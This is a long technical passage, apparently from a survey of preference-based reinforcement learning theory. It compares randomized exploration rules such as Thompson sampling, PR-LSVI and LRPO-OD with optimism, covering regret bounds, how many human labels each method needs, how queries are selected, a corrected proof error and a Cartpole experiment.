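The learner could instead explore once, fit a model of the transitions and use it to plan for every later draw. Suppose every episode counts toward regret and the initial exploration takes N episodes. Ignoring factors that depend on the size of the problem, exploration adds up to about N to the regret, and the model's errors of about 1/√N per round add about T/√N over T rounds. The total is smallest when N is about T^(2/3), which gives regret of that order. For T = 10,000 this is about 460, compared with 100 for √T.

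Schlaginhaufen and colleagues regard oracles that explore without a reward as efficient in theory, but note that practical methods such as PPO don't work this way. PR-LSVI doesn't need such an oracle, since it learns the transitions from the same runs that are included in its regret bound.

### Every reward, or the average reward

The theorem for Randomized Preference Optimization is a worst-case guarantee. It holds for every θ\* whose length is at most a given bound. The only randomness is in the answers, the draws, the oracle and the trajectories. For PbTS, Wu and Sun bound the Bayesian regret, which also averages over rewards and transition laws drawn from a known prior.

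The Bayesian proof is easier. If the prior is right, then given the data so far, the true reward and transition law have the same distribution as the ones the learner draws. The best gain therefore has the same average under both, and the expected shortfall is zero. Wu and Sun's proof needs neither the tangent plane nor wider draws. In linear bandits, this reduces the regret bound from d√(dT) to d√T. The PbTS bound has no such reduction, because the theorem covers much more general rewards. For linear rewards, the bound's reward term is of order κ√(d³T), with the same power of d as the bound for Randomized Preference Optimization but a worse dependence on κ.

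Average regret can also be low even when regret is high for a rare type of human. If the Bayesian regret over 10,000 rounds is 100, the regret for a type with a prior probability of one in a thousand could still be 100,000, or 10 per round.

A wrong prior is a more serious problem. *On Worst-case Regret of Linear Thompson Sampling* (Hamidi and Bayati, 2020) constructs linear bandits in which Thompson sampling without wider draws keeps failing for a number of rounds exponential in d. The learner assumes that the prior and the noise both have variance 1, but the true variances differ from each other.

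In one construction, the features come in pairs. The learner tries each feature once and then chooses one feature of each pair to try again. It tends to retry the one that looked better, and because the assumed variances are wrong, this leaves a small bias in the estimated sum of the pair's weights. From then on, the learner chooses between doing nothing and an action that combines all the features. The biases of the d pairs add up to about √d in the estimated value of that action, while the random part of the draw stays about the same size as d grows. The action has a constant chance of being the better choice, but the learner almost never picks it, and doing nothing gives it no new information.

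This can happen even when the rewards contain no noise. Hamidi and Bayati emphasize that the standard optimistic algorithm does not fail this way. A preference learner could fail similarly if the comparator kept scoring highest under its draws, because it would then compare a policy with itself. The tangent-plane argument rules this out for Randomized Preference Optimization without any prior, as long as the confidence ellipsoid contains θ\*.

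## Which pairs are worth a human label?

After running two policies, the learner has to decide whether to show the trajectories to a human. This is much easier than finding the pair of policies with the largest exploration bonus, which is NP-hard. Once the two trajectories exist, the learner knows their feature difference x and only has to compute the bonus ‖x‖_{V⁻¹}. With 100 features and V⁻¹ in memory, that takes about 10,000 multiplications. The learner can therefore choose policies by randomization and use the bonus to select which pairs of trajectories a human labels.

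### Asking when plausible rewards disagree

PR-LSVI, the algorithm of Wu and Sun that adds noise to both rewards and value estimates, makes this decision after every pair of runs. Take two weight vectors θ₀ and θ₁, drawn independently from the Gaussian that also supplies the algorithm's random rewards, with mean θ̂ and covariance s²V⁻¹. Each vector predicts a reward difference between the two trajectories. The learner requests a label only if the two predictions differ by more than a threshold ε on average:

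E|⟨θ₀ − θ₁, x⟩| > ε.

The vector θ₀ − θ₁ is Gaussian with mean zero and covariance 2s²V⁻¹, so ⟨θ₀ − θ₁, x⟩ is a normal variable with standard deviation √2·s‖x‖_{V⁻¹}. The average absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. The average disagreement is therefore

(2s/√π)·‖x‖_{V⁻¹},

or about 1.13s times the exploration bonus of the two trajectories.

For the delivery robot with s = 3 and diagonal entries of 100 and 1 in V, the average disagreement is 0.34 for a pair that differs by one parcel and 3.4 for a pair that differs by one collision. With ε = 1, the learner asks only about the collision pair. Each label adds 1 to the second entry of V, while skipped pairs leave V unchanged. If s stays the same, the learner stops asking about single collisions after 11 labels.

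Wu and Sun suggest estimating the average disagreement by drawing many reward models. Sampling is unnecessary for linear rewards, which have a formula for the average, but it also works when there is no formula. PbTS, their algorithm for nonlinear rewards, applies the same test to reward functions drawn from its posterior. If the disagreements are roughly normal, a hundred pairs of draws estimate the average with a typical error of about 8%.

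### How many labels does the threshold save?

Let B bound the length of the reward weights, let H be the number of steps, and let γ = √(κ + B²). Wu and Sun prove that with high probability, ignoring logarithms and constants,

regret ≤ εT√d + d³H^(5/2)γ√T + d^(17/2)H^(11/2)γ³,

labels ≤ d⁴γ⁴/ε².

The term εT√d comes from skipping questions. A skipped pair has a bonus of at most √π·ε/(2s), and the drawn weights lie within about s√d of the estimate, so the error in the predicted reward difference is at most about ε√d.

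The elliptical potential lemma bounds the number of labels. V grows only when the learner gets a label, so the lemma limits the sum of the squared bonuses over labelled pairs to 2d times a logarithm. Each of these squared bonuses is above πε²/(4s²), so the number of labels is less than the limit on the sum divided by πε²/(4s²).

Setting ε = T^(−β) gives the tradeoff mentioned at the start, with regret of order T^(1−β) and about T^(2β) labels. (This exponent has nothing to do with the radius β of the confidence ellipsoid.)

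These exponents are the best possible. *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) studies contextual dueling bandits, where the learner sees a situation each round and picks two actions to compare. It proves that every algorithm has regret of at least order √T on some problem, and that an algorithm with expected regret of at most order T^(1−β) needs at least order T^(2β) labels on some problem. These bounds also apply to reinforcement learning, which includes one-step decision processes as a special case.

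A problem with two actions shows where the exponents come from. Suppose one action is better by a small amount Δ. A learner needs on the order of 1/Δ² labels to identify the better action. Without them, it picks the worse one about half the time, so its regret over T rounds is about ΔT/2. If Δ = T^(−β), the learner either uses about T^(2β) labels or has regret of order T^(1−β). For example, with a gap of 0.01 and 100 million rounds, it either uses about 10,000 labels or has regret of about 500,000.

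The match is only in the dependence on T, and the other factors in the upper bound are very large. For example, if d = 10 features, κ is about 5, B = 1 and β = 1/4, then γ⁴ = 36 and the bound on labels is 360,000·√T. This falls below one label per round only after about 1.3 × 10¹¹ rounds, or about 4,000 years at one round per second. With the constants and logarithms from the proof included and δ = 0.05, the threshold rises to about 5 × 10³⁴ rounds. The regret bound isn't much better, since its last term is 4.6 billion even for tasks with a single step.

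Much of the bound's size comes from the proof rather than the rule. Before applying the elliptical potential lemma, Wu and Sun divide by the largest possible disagreement, which multiplies the bound by about d²γ². Applying the lemma directly to the squared bonuses, as in the argument above, gives d²γ²/ε². In the example, this is 600·√T, which falls below one label per round after 360,000 rounds, or after about 3 × 10¹⁷ rounds with all constants included. The bound for PbTS, which holds on average over the prior, is κ²d²/ε² for linear rewards and falls below one label per round after about 6 million rounds, ignoring constants. In practice, a learner using the threshold would have to choose ε by experiment.

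### When the winner is already clear

The disagreement doesn't depend on the estimate θ̂, so the learner may ask about a pair even if it already knows which trajectory is better. Suppose only two reward functions are plausible. For one pair of trajectories they predict reward differences of −3 and 3, and for another pair they predict 7 and 13. The disagreement is 6 in both cases. But for the second pair, the human almost certainly prefers the same trajectory under either function.

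Sekhari and colleagues' algorithm, AURORA, avoids such questions. It keeps a version space of preference functions, lists every action that is best under at least one of them, and requests a label only if the list has more than one action.

This saves many labels on easy problems. Let Δ now be the smallest margin by which the best action beats any other, over all situations, and let d be the Eluder dimension. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, AURORA's regret is at most min(√T, d/Δ), and it requests at most min(T, d²/Δ²) labels. With d = 2 and Δ = 0.2, the label bound is about 100, even over a million rounds. The lower bound still holds because its hard problems have margins that shrink as T grows. AURORA doesn't need to know Δ, whereas PR-LSVI needs a value for ε in advance.

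However, AURORA has to search the version space in every round, and a list of whole policies could be far too long to store. Sekhari and colleagues extend the method to tasks with many steps by running one copy of AURORA for each step, but they change the feedback. An expert compares two actions in the same state by how much reward would follow each one if the expert's own policy took over afterwards. The learner then only has to match the expert, although it can sometimes do better.

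Another way to avoid obvious questions is to measure how much the answer would tell the learner about the reward. Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, do this for simulated robots. They choose the pairs with the highest information gain:

(uncertainty about the answer) − (average uncertainty that would remain if the reward were known).

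The uncertainty here is the entropy, which is one bit for a fair coin toss. The second term subtracts the uncertainty that comes only from the human's inconsistency. If the two reward functions in the example are equally plausible, the information gain is about 0.72 bits for the first pair and 0.0004 bits for the second. The exploration bonus is the same for both pairs because the design matrix doesn't account for the slope of the sigmoid.

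Their method also chooses the questions for the human separately from the actions the robot carries out. The robot plans by simulating many action sequences in a learned model of its environment, keeping the best ones and sampling new sequences near them. The simulated trajectories form a pool of candidate questions, so the human can judge behaviour the robot has never carried out. The pool includes trajectories from early in the search, because the last ones are often so similar that the human's answers would be unreliable. The method has no regret guarantee.

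### Collecting pairs first and labels later

PR-LSVI decides immediately whether to query each pair, so the program has to wait for a human label after each query. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues propose LRPO-OD, a version of Randomized Preference Optimization that collects labels in batches. The added letters stand for "lazy" updates and "optimal design".

The introduction to the LRPO-OD paper states that Wu and Sun's work doesn't address how to reduce feedback or select queries actively. This is a mistake, because the threshold in their PR-LSVI algorithm does both, and their theorem bounds the number of labels. Unlike PR-LSVI, LRPO-OD compares candidate pairs with one another and sends the chosen ones to the human together.

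A batch works as follows:

1. The learner keeps the estimate θ̂, the design matrix V and the comparator policy fixed. In each round, it draws a new reward, runs the resulting policy and the comparator, and puts the pair of trajectories in a pool without asking for a label.
2. It adds each feature difference to a second matrix W, which equals V at the start of the batch. W is what the design matrix would be if the human had labelled every pair in the pool.
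3. When det W exceeds (1 + C)·det V, for a constant C chosen in advance, the learner stops collecting and selects pairs from the pool.
4. The human, or several people in parallel, label the selected pairs. The learner updates V and θ̂, computes a new comparator and starts the next batch.

The determinant is a sensible trigger because the confidence ellipsoid's volume shrinks as the determinant grows. With C = 1, the learner waits until labels for the whole pool would shrink the volume by about 30%.

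As the learner becomes more certain, each pair adds less information, so the batches grow. With a single feature, a difference of 1 in every round, λ = 1 and C = 1, the first four batches contain 2, 4, 8 and 16 pairs. For two features, differences of length at most 1 and λ close to 1, the theorem allows at most 24 batches in 10,000 rounds.

During a batch, the determinants of V and W differ by at most a factor of 1 + C, so the bonus computed with V is at most √(1 + C) times the bonus computed with W. Using an old estimate therefore multiplies the regret bound by the same factor, which is about 1.4 for C = 1.

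### Choosing from the pool

LRPO-OD selects pairs using D-optimal design, a method from the statistics of experiments. A D-optimal design is the choice of measurements that maximizes the determinant of the design matrix, and so minimizes the volume of the confidence ellipsoid.

The D-optimal design also keeps the largest uncertainty small. By the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem, if the learner spreads n labels over the pool in the D-optimal proportions, every pair's squared bonus is at most d/n, apart from rounding. With d = 10 features and n = 1,000 labels, no pair would have a bonus above 0.1.

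Finding the best set of pairs for a fixed number of labels is a hard combinatorial problem, so LRPO-OD greedily adds the pair that increases the determinant the most at each step. This is always the pair with the largest exploration bonus, which the learner can find by going through the list.

The greedy method works well because log det V is submodular, meaning it has diminishing returns. Adding a pair to a selection increases log det V by at most as much as adding it to only part of that selection. Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved that if a submodular function never decreases as items are added, the greedy method achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest possible gain for the same number of picks.

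LRPO-OD stops selecting pairs as soon as det V reaches det W, the value det V would have if the human had labelled every pair in the pool once. Suppose the robot starts a batch with det V = 100 and collects three pairs that differ by one parcel, then one that differs by a collision. W has diagonal entries of 103 and 2, so det W = 206 and the batch ends. The greedy method picks the collision pair, which raises det V to 200. That pair still has the largest bonus, so the method picks it again, which raises det V to 300 and ends the selection. The learner needs two labels instead of four, but both are for the collision pair.

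This holds beyond the example. Leaving out any pair with a nonzero feature difference makes the determinant smaller than det W, so a selection without repeats reaches the target only if it contains every such pair. Apart from skipping pairs with no feature difference, the rule as defined can save labels only by repeating questions. Under the Bradley–Terry model, repeated answers are independent. But a person who sees the same two trajectories twice will probably give the same answer, and the second label will then add much less information than the design matrix indicates. Asking several people would help if their disagreements behaved like the model's noise.

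### An inequality that runs the wrong way

The proof that there are few batches contains an error. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues write in an appendix that the greedy method ensures

det V ≥ det W/(1 − 1/e),

so that the selected labels would always give a determinant at least 1.58 times that of the full pool. This is false. If all pairs in the pool have the same feature difference, the greedy method can only repeat that question, and it stops when det V = det W. The theorem on greedy selection limits how far the selection can fall short of the best one. It doesn't guarantee that the selection beats the full pool.

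The conclusion survives with a slightly larger constant. Write V for the design matrix at the start of a batch and V′ for the one at the end. If the selection stops early, det V′ is at least det W, which is more than (1 + C)·det V. Otherwise, the learner has used as many labels as there are pairs in the pool, and the greedy guarantee gives

log det V′ − log det V ≥ (1 − 1/e)(log det W − log det V) ≥ (1 − 1/e)·log(1 + C).

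Each batch therefore multiplies the determinant by at least (1 + C)^0.63, which is 1.55 for C = 1. The number of batches still grows only logarithmically with T, but the bound is 1.58 times the one in the theorem. In the example with 10,000 rounds, the bound rises from 24 batches to 38, while the faulty inequality would have given 14.

The regret bound keeps the same order. Its proof uses a separate lemma that applies the greedy guarantee in the right direction, and summing the batches' gains as above worsens the bound by only a constant factor.

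Neither result guarantees that LRPO-OD saves labels. The theorem limits how often the learner must wait for answers, but the number of labels could still be as large as T. Sekhari and colleagues' lower bound implies that no algorithm can do better in the worst case, up to constants, while keeping regret of order √T.

### Balancing a pole with at most 150 labels

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues compared three variants of their algorithm on Cartpole, a pole-balancing task. Randomized Preference Optimization collects labels in every round, LRPO collects them in batches, and LRPO-OD also selects pairs from each batch. A program generated the preferences from the task's built-in reward.

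Each variant ran with ten random seeds. The learner had five pairs of 150-step trajectories in each of 30 rounds, so it could use at most 150 labels. The baseline, PPO trained on the true reward, used 4.9 million reward evaluations.

All three variants performed about as well as the baseline. LRPO-OD reached the highest reward and used clearly fewer labels than the other two. It also needed the fewest labels in the pure-exploration version.

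The experiment doesn't show how much of the saving comes from choosing good questions, because Schlaginhaufen and colleagues didn't test a learner that gets labels for the same small number of pairs chosen at random. Cartpole is an easy task, so perhaps any 50 or 100 pairs would have been enough. Repeating a question may also help more in this experiment than it would with people, if the program generates a new random answer each time.

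The experiment included no optimistic method either, so it can't show whether randomized exploration needs more labels than optimism, as the bounds suggest. It also left out PR-LSVI, whose threshold would have been a natural comparison for the greedy selection. All three variants used the hand-set noise scale, which is lower than the theorems require.

The preference learner used few labels but a lot of simulation. It took 900 PPO steps in total, while the baseline's count of reward evaluations corresponds to 50 PPO steps with 4,096 copies of the task running in parallel. If the steps were the same size in both cases, the preference learner simulated about 88 million moves of the cart, 18 times as many as the baseline. All 30 rounds took less than three minutes on the computer used for the experiment.

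## What does tractability cost, and can optimism be made tractable?

Randomized exploration replaces an NP-hard search with ordinary planning. The cost is easiest to see in a simpler problem, where a person gives each trajectory a numerical score instead of comparing two. Efroni and colleagues analysed both rules there, for a decision process with S states, A actions and H steps whose transition law the learner knows. Every state–action pair has its own unknown reward, so the number of features is d = SA. These are their results for K episodes, ignoring logarithms:

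| Rule | Regret | Computation per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Optimism | SAH√K | Maximizing a convex function over policies (hard) |
| Thompson sampling | (SA)^(3/2)·H√K | About (SA)³ + S²A(H + A) operations |

With ten states, two actions and ten steps, the regret bounds over K episodes are 200√K for optimism and 894√K for Thompson sampling. After 10,000 episodes, the bounds are 20,000 and 89,400, while a learner that received no reward would have a regret of at most 100,000. The guarantee for Thompson sampling is barely informative by then, but Thompson sampling needs only about 10,000 operations to find each policy.

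The bounds differ by a factor of √(SA), the √d that comes from wider random draws. If the transition law is also unknown, the bound for the tractable method grows by another factor of √(SH), or 10 in this example. Efroni and colleagues handle the unknown transitions with optimism, adding a bonus of about H/√N to the drawn reward of each state–action pair, where N is the number of visits so far. Dynamic programming can maximize these bonuses, so the learner only has to randomize over the reward.

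### Turning preferences into rewards

Existing algorithms might also learn from preferences if something translated the answers into rewards for them. Wang, Liu and Jin, in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, built such a translator, which sits between the human and a reinforcement learning algorithm:

1. Run a random policy once and keep its trajectory τ₀ as a fixed opponent.
2. When the algorithm requests the reward of a trajectory τ, check how much the plausible reward functions disagree about the reward difference between τ and τ₀.
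3. If they agree to within 2ε₀, return the difference under any one of them, without asking the human.
4. Otherwise, have the human compare τ with τ₀ m times, and convert the share of wins into a reward difference by inverting the sigmoid. Return this number, and discard the reward functions that fit the answers badly.

For example, if τ wins 73% of the time, the returned reward is about 1. Because the rewards it receives are slightly wrong, the algorithm must be able to find a policy within ε of the best even when every reward is off by up to a tolerance g(ε). If it can, it needs as many episodes as it would with the true rewards, and about κ²d²/g(ε)² labels.

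The number of repetitions m is of order κ²d/ε₀². With two features, a largest reward difference of 3 and ε₀ = 0.1, this means nearly 100,000 answers about the same two trajectories. The proof treats these answers as independent. Wang and colleagues doubt the independence assumption when they extend the method to rankings that contain many copies of two items, but the basic method also depends on it.

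The amount of computation depends on which algorithm receives the rewards. If the human compares single steps, the learner can use a standard optimistic algorithm with a separate bonus for each state–action pair, which is efficient when there are finitely many states and actions. Optimism is therefore tractable if people can judge the immediate reward of one action on its own, which seems hard to do for a single moment of a robot's walk.

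If the human compares whole trajectories, the algorithm has to learn from one score per trajectory. Wang and colleagues use an optimistic method that searches a set of plausible models, but they don't claim the search is efficient. The Thompson sampling method for trajectory scores could replace it but would need to tolerate errors in the scores. Wang and colleagues have a general procedure that makes any algorithm tolerate errors of about 1/C, where C is the number of episodes the algorithm needs. Since C is usually of order 1/ε², the number of labels would grow like 1/ε⁴ instead of 1/ε².

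### The preference results side by side

The table leaves out logarithms and, except where shown, the number of steps. "Linear process" means a linear Markov decision process.

| Method | Setting | Guarantee | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dueling RL | Finite process, known transitions | Regret κd√T | Search over pairs of policies (hard) |
| Chen, Zhong and colleagues | Linear process, win probability linear in features | Regret d√(HT) | Search over policies and preference functions (hard) |
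| PR-LSVI | Linear process | Regret d³√(κT) | Dynamic programming with noise |
| PbTS | Known prior, linear reward | Average regret κ√(d³T) | Posterior draw, then planning |
| Randomized Preference Optimization | Any process with an RL oracle | Regret √(κd³T) | One oracle call per round |
| REGIME | Linear reward | κ²d²/ε² labels | Search for the most uncertain pair (hard) |
| Wang and colleagues, trajectories | General models | κ²d³/ε² labels | Search over plausible models |
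| Wang and colleagues, single steps | Finite process | κ²(HSA)²/ε² labels | Dynamic programming with bonuses |
| Randomized Preference Optimization, draws around zero | Any process with an RL oracle | κd³/ε² labels | One oracle call per round |

Some differences in the table have causes other than the choice between optimism and randomization. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues note that their regret bound improves PR-LSVI's dependence on d from d³ to d^(3/2). But PR-LSVI's bound also includes the regret from learning the transitions, which theirs leaves out.

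A fair comparison uses the same confidence ellipsoid for both rules. The regret bounds are then d√(κT) for optimism and √(κd³T) for randomized exploration. To bring the average regret per round below ε, optimism needs about κd²/ε² rounds and randomized exploration needs about κd³/ε². With d = 100 features, randomized exploration's regret bound is 10 times as large, and it needs about 100 times as many rounds.

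These ratios compare upper bounds, so the real gap may be smaller or reversed. Abeille and colleagues cite two empirical papers in which randomized algorithms with worse guarantees outperformed optimistic ones.

### Is the extra √d real?

Drawing with less noise is the obvious way to remove the factor, but it can't work for every problem. In a linear bandit, the original form of Thompson sampling uses a covariance of about V⁻¹ instead of β²V⁻¹, so a typical draw lands near the edge of the confidence ellipsoid. In Hamidi and Bayati's constructions, the learner gets stuck on an action that loses reward and provides no information, which Abeille and colleagues call a "trap".

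They also proved that the narrower draws are enough for some action sets. If the set is smooth and strongly convex, like a ball, the regret over n rounds is of order d√n, the same as for optimism. On a ball, any small change in the reward vector slightly changes the best action. Even a pessimistic draw therefore leads the learner to try a new action, and a small change of action loses little reward.

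The feature expectations of a finite decision process form a polytope instead. A small change in the reward usually leaves the same corner optimal, but a slightly larger one can make the learner jump to a distant corner. For this reason, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues say that the result doesn't directly apply to their setting. Continuous actions don't necessarily remove the problem. For example, if a robot picks a point in a disc at each of two steps, and each step has its own features, the possible total features form the product of two discs, which has flat parts and sharp edges.

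*Randomized Exploration for Linear Bandits via Absolute Perturbations* (Kitamura, Liu and Szepesvári, 2026) tested the narrower draws on a problem close to a decision process. The learner moves through a two-lane graph, choosing at each stage whether to switch lanes, and observes only the noisy total cost of the path. Over 250,000 rounds, the narrower draws gave much lower regret than the wider ones. But their regret grew roughly like d^1.5 as the number of features, d, rose from 15 to 25, whereas on a ball it grew roughly like d.

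This is some evidence that the factor is real for paths through a graph. But the path gets longer as the number of features grows, so the experiment can't separate the effects of more features and more steps. The range is also narrow. Between 15 and 25 features, regret would grow by a factor of 1.7 if it scaled like d, and by 2.2 if it scaled like d^1.5.

For numerical scores, a different kind of algorithm avoids the factor. Efroni and colleagues asked whether the structure of decision processes allows a better bound. *Near-optimal Regret Using Policy Optimization in Online MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* (Lancewicki and Mansour, 2025) shows that it does when the learner knows the transition law. The paper's efficient algorithm has regret of order H²√(SAK) + H³√K, and no algorithm can improve on the first term by more than logarithmic factors.

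In their setting, rewards can differ between steps, so there are HSA unknown numbers instead of SA. With this change, Efroni and colleagues' bounds become H²SA√K for optimism and H^(5/2)·(SA)^(3/2)·√K for Thompson sampling. For ten states, two actions and ten steps, the bounds are 2,000√K for optimism and about 28,000√K for Thompson sampling, compared with about 1,450√K for the new algorithm. Lancewicki and Mansour point out that an efficient bandit algorithm from 2016 already achieves H²SA√K.

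The new algorithm estimates the average total loss of the runs that take action a in state s at step h, for each s, a and h, rather than building a confidence ellipsoid. The losses before step h don't depend on the action at step h, so comparing these totals ranks the actions in a state correctly. To estimate a total, the algorithm divides the score of each run that takes action a in state s at step h by the probability of doing so. It then shifts each state's action probabilities towards the actions with lower estimated losses, and uses per-step bonuses to account for rarely visited states.

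Finding the exact optimistic policy is hard, but for trajectory scores with known transitions, efficient learners can still match or beat the guarantee of optimism. It isn't clear whether this holds for preferences. The argument requires the observed score to be a sum over steps, but under the Bradley–Terry model the probability of winning is a sigmoid of such a sum. If the probability were 1/2 plus the reward difference, as Novoseller and colleagues assume, each label would be a noisy score and the method should work for preferences too.

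### Optimism on average

Kitamura and colleagues also propose a small change to Thompson sampling, which they call Absolute Thompson Sampling. The original rule adds a random term to each action's estimated value. When this term is negative, the learner underestimates an uncertain action. The new rule adds the term's absolute value instead.

They work with linear bandits, but the rule translates directly to preferences. Let ξ be a vector of d independent standard normal numbers, and let x = φ(π) − φ(π′) be the feature difference from a comparator chosen beforehand. The learner maximizes

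⟨θ̂, x⟩ + √(π/2)·β·|⟨V^(−1/2)ξ, x⟩|,

where the π under the square root is the number 3.14. For a fixed x, the absolute value is √(2/π)·‖x‖_{V⁻¹} on average, so the second term averages β‖x‖_{V⁻¹}, which is exactly the optimistic bonus.

Under the new rule, the policy that the optimistic rule would choose has an average score equal to its optimistic value. The learner picks the policy with the highest score for each draw, so the maximum score is, on average, at least as large as the maximum under the optimistic rule. The proof can then follow the one for optimism, without separately bounding the loss from unlucky draws.

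The rule is also easy to compute. An absolute value is the larger of a number and its negative, so the learner calls the RL oracle once with the noise added to θ̂ and once with it subtracted. It keeps the policy with the larger predicted gain.

Suppose the delivery robot can't use policy C, which collides more often. With the same estimate and design matrix as before, ordinary Thompson sampling still runs the informative policy B in about 37% of rounds. Absolute Thompson Sampling tries both signs and runs B in about 73% of rounds.

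The regret bound for linear bandits is still of order d^(3/2)·√K, as for ordinary Thompson sampling. The average of the random term equals the optimistic bonus only for a fixed x, but the learner chooses x after the noise is drawn and so favours policies that happen to align with the noise. In the experiments, the new rule did somewhat worse than ordinary Thompson sampling on all three test problems. Without the constant √(π/2) ≈ 1.25, it did about as well or slightly better.

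An ensemble version draws N noise vectors, divides each by √(2 log N), and keeps the largest result over all the vectors and both signs, which requires 2N oracle calls. As N grows, the objective converges to the optimistic one, but Kitamura and colleagues have no guarantee for any finite N. In experiments with N = d, regret grew roughly linearly with d on a ball and on a hypercube. On the ball, regret remained well above the optimistic algorithm's. They report no results for the ensemble on the path problem.

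### Ways to keep optimism

If there are only a few candidate policies, the learner can check them all. Zhang and colleagues, whose work on optimistic linear bandits includes the hardness result for box-shaped action sets, note that this takes about d² operations per corner of the action set, where d is the number of features. With 100 features and 1,000 candidate policies, finding the best challenger to a given comparator takes about ten million operations. A full decision process has far too many policies for this, so the learner would have to search a short list, and its regret would be measured against the best policy on that list.

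Zhang and colleagues' new solvers find the optimistic action when the action set is an ellipsoid centred at zero. They take roughly d³ operations in d dimensions and work even with more than 1,000 dimensions. An ellipsoid could describe the options in a single decision with continuous actions, but not the feature expectations of a finite decision process. Learning from preferences also involves subtracting a comparator, which moves the centre away from zero, so the solvers would need adapting even for single decisions.

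A more widely applicable approach changes the set of plausible rewards instead of the set of policies. Let f(θ) again be the best gain over the comparator under the reward θ. One oracle call computes f(θ). Since f is convex, its maximum over a polytope is at a corner. If the learner replaces the confidence ellipsoid with a polytope that contains it and has few corners, it can compute f at every corner and choose the one where f is largest.

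Afsharrad, Moradipari and Lall (2023), in *Convex Methods for Constrained Linear Bandits*, use the set

‖V^(1/2)(θ − θ̂)‖₁ ≤ √d·β,

where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of z's coordinates. This set contains the ellipsoid because ‖z‖₁ is never more than √d times the ordinary length of z. Its corners are the 2d vectors θ̂ ± √d·β·V^(−1/2)e_i, where e_i has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. The idea goes back to Dani, Hayes and Kakade (2008), in *Stochastic Linear Optimization under Bandit Feedback*, which Afsharrad and colleagues cite for the hardness of the exact problem.

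In the robot example, the corners are (1.42, 0), (0.58, 0), (1, 4.24) and (1, −4.24). The best gains over the comparator at these corners are 1.42, 0.58, 4.24 and 4.24, respectively. After solving four planning problems, the learner therefore runs B or C, as the exact optimistic rule would.

The regret proof needs only one change. The chosen corner θ̃ is at a distance of √d·β from θ̂, measured with V, and θ\* is within β. The loss of a round is therefore at most

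⟨θ̃ − θ\*, x⟩ ≤ (1 + √d)·β‖x‖_{V⁻¹},

compared with 2β‖x‖_{V⁻¹} for the ellipsoid. The √d is back, this time without any randomness.

Afsharrad and colleagues tested the method on a disc with a constraint on average cost. Its regret was only slightly higher than that of a variant that solves the exact problem whenever a certain condition holds. But the test used two features, so √d was about 1.4, and it can't show how the two methods compare in high dimensions.

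More corners would allow a tighter fit, but not by much. In coordinates where the ellipsoid is the unit ball, suppose a polytope has N corners at distance R from the centre. If it contains the ball, then for every direction u, some corner v must satisfy ⟨u, v⟩ ≥ 1. For a random direction, a given corner does this with probability at most e^(−d/(2R²)), so N must be at least e^(d/(2R²)), which means

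R ≥ √(d/(2 log N)).

With 100 features and a million corners, R is still at least 1.9. To keep R below a fixed number as d grows, N has to grow exponentially. The 2N rewards in the ensemble version of Absolute Thompson Sampling are also the corners of a polytope, in this case a random one, so this kind of argument can improve its bound by only a logarithmic factor unless N is exponentially large. If its regret does grow like d, proving it will require a different argument.

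Cassel, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Regret in Linear MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback*, make optimism tractable with random draws. Their learner gets a score for each trajectory. In every episode it draws about log(K/δ) reward vectors, plans for each, and follows the policy with the highest predicted value. With that many draws, at least one is almost certainly optimistic. Their regret bound for linear Markov decision processes is of order √(d⁵H⁷K).

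The same method would work for Randomized Preference Optimization. In each round, the learner would make several draws and keep the policy with the largest predicted gain over the comparator. Each draw reaches the true best gain with probability at least 0.159, so for T = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the learner needs about 71 draws per round to be optimistic in every round with probability 95%. The proof would then no longer include the factor 1/p, which is the waiting time between optimistic draws.

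The next table compares the rules for 100 features, T = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. The last column gives the factor that multiplies β and the sum of the exploration bonuses in the regret bound. It omits smaller terms and the step from expected to observed bonuses. The entry for Absolute Thompson Sampling assumes that the bandit proof also holds for preferences, which seems likely because the learner fixes the comparator before drawing the noise.

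| Rule | Oracle calls per round | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Exact optimism | No efficient method known | 2 |
| Corners of the ℓ1 set | 200 | 11 |
| Absolute Thompson Sampling | 2 | About 14 |
| Best of 71 draws | 71 | About 69 |
| Single draw | 1 | About 1,500 |

All the tractable rules have a multiplier that grows at least like √d, but their constants differ widely. The bound for a single draw is about 100 times as large as the bound for two oracle calls. Part of this gap comes from a loose estimate of how long the random vectors can be. A sharper estimate would reduce the multiplier to about 17 for 71 draws and about 370 for a single draw.

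The corner method can also choose pairs when only the final policy matters. For each i, the learner treats V^(−1/2)e_i as a reward vector and finds the policies with the highest and lowest value, which takes 2d oracle calls in total. Of these d pairs, it compares the one with the largest gap in value. That pair's exploration bonus is at least 1/√d of the largest possible, because the largest coordinate of a vector is at least 1/√d of its length. With 100 features, this guarantees a tenth of the largest bonus in every round, whereas a single random draw guarantees about a twentieth in one round out of six. In the three-step chain with λ = 4, the method finds a pair with the largest possible bonus, such as (+, −, −) and (−, +, +).

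The ℓ1 set, Absolute Thompson Sampling and the best of several draws all work for any decision process with an RL oracle, because the learner only plans for a fixed reward.

### What randomization doesn't fix

Every bound here for the Bradley–Terry model contains κ or its square root, whichever rule the learner uses. If the largest reward difference is 10, √κ exceeds √d whenever the problem has fewer than 22,000 features. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues explain that basing the confidence set on the second derivatives of the likelihood removes √κ from its radius, but the factor then reappears in the regret bound. They keep V because the learner can update it and its inverse with little computation after each label.

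The learner must also solve a new reinforcement learning problem in every round. For ten states, two actions and ten steps, dynamic programming takes about 2,000 operations, so even 200 oracle calls per round take little compute. If each call means training a neural network, 10,000 rounds require 10,000 training runs with a single draw per round, and two million with the 200 corners of the ℓ1 set for 100 features.

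Labelling in batches doesn't reduce this number, but several computers could train the policies of one batch in parallel. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues leave open whether fewer oracle calls would be enough.

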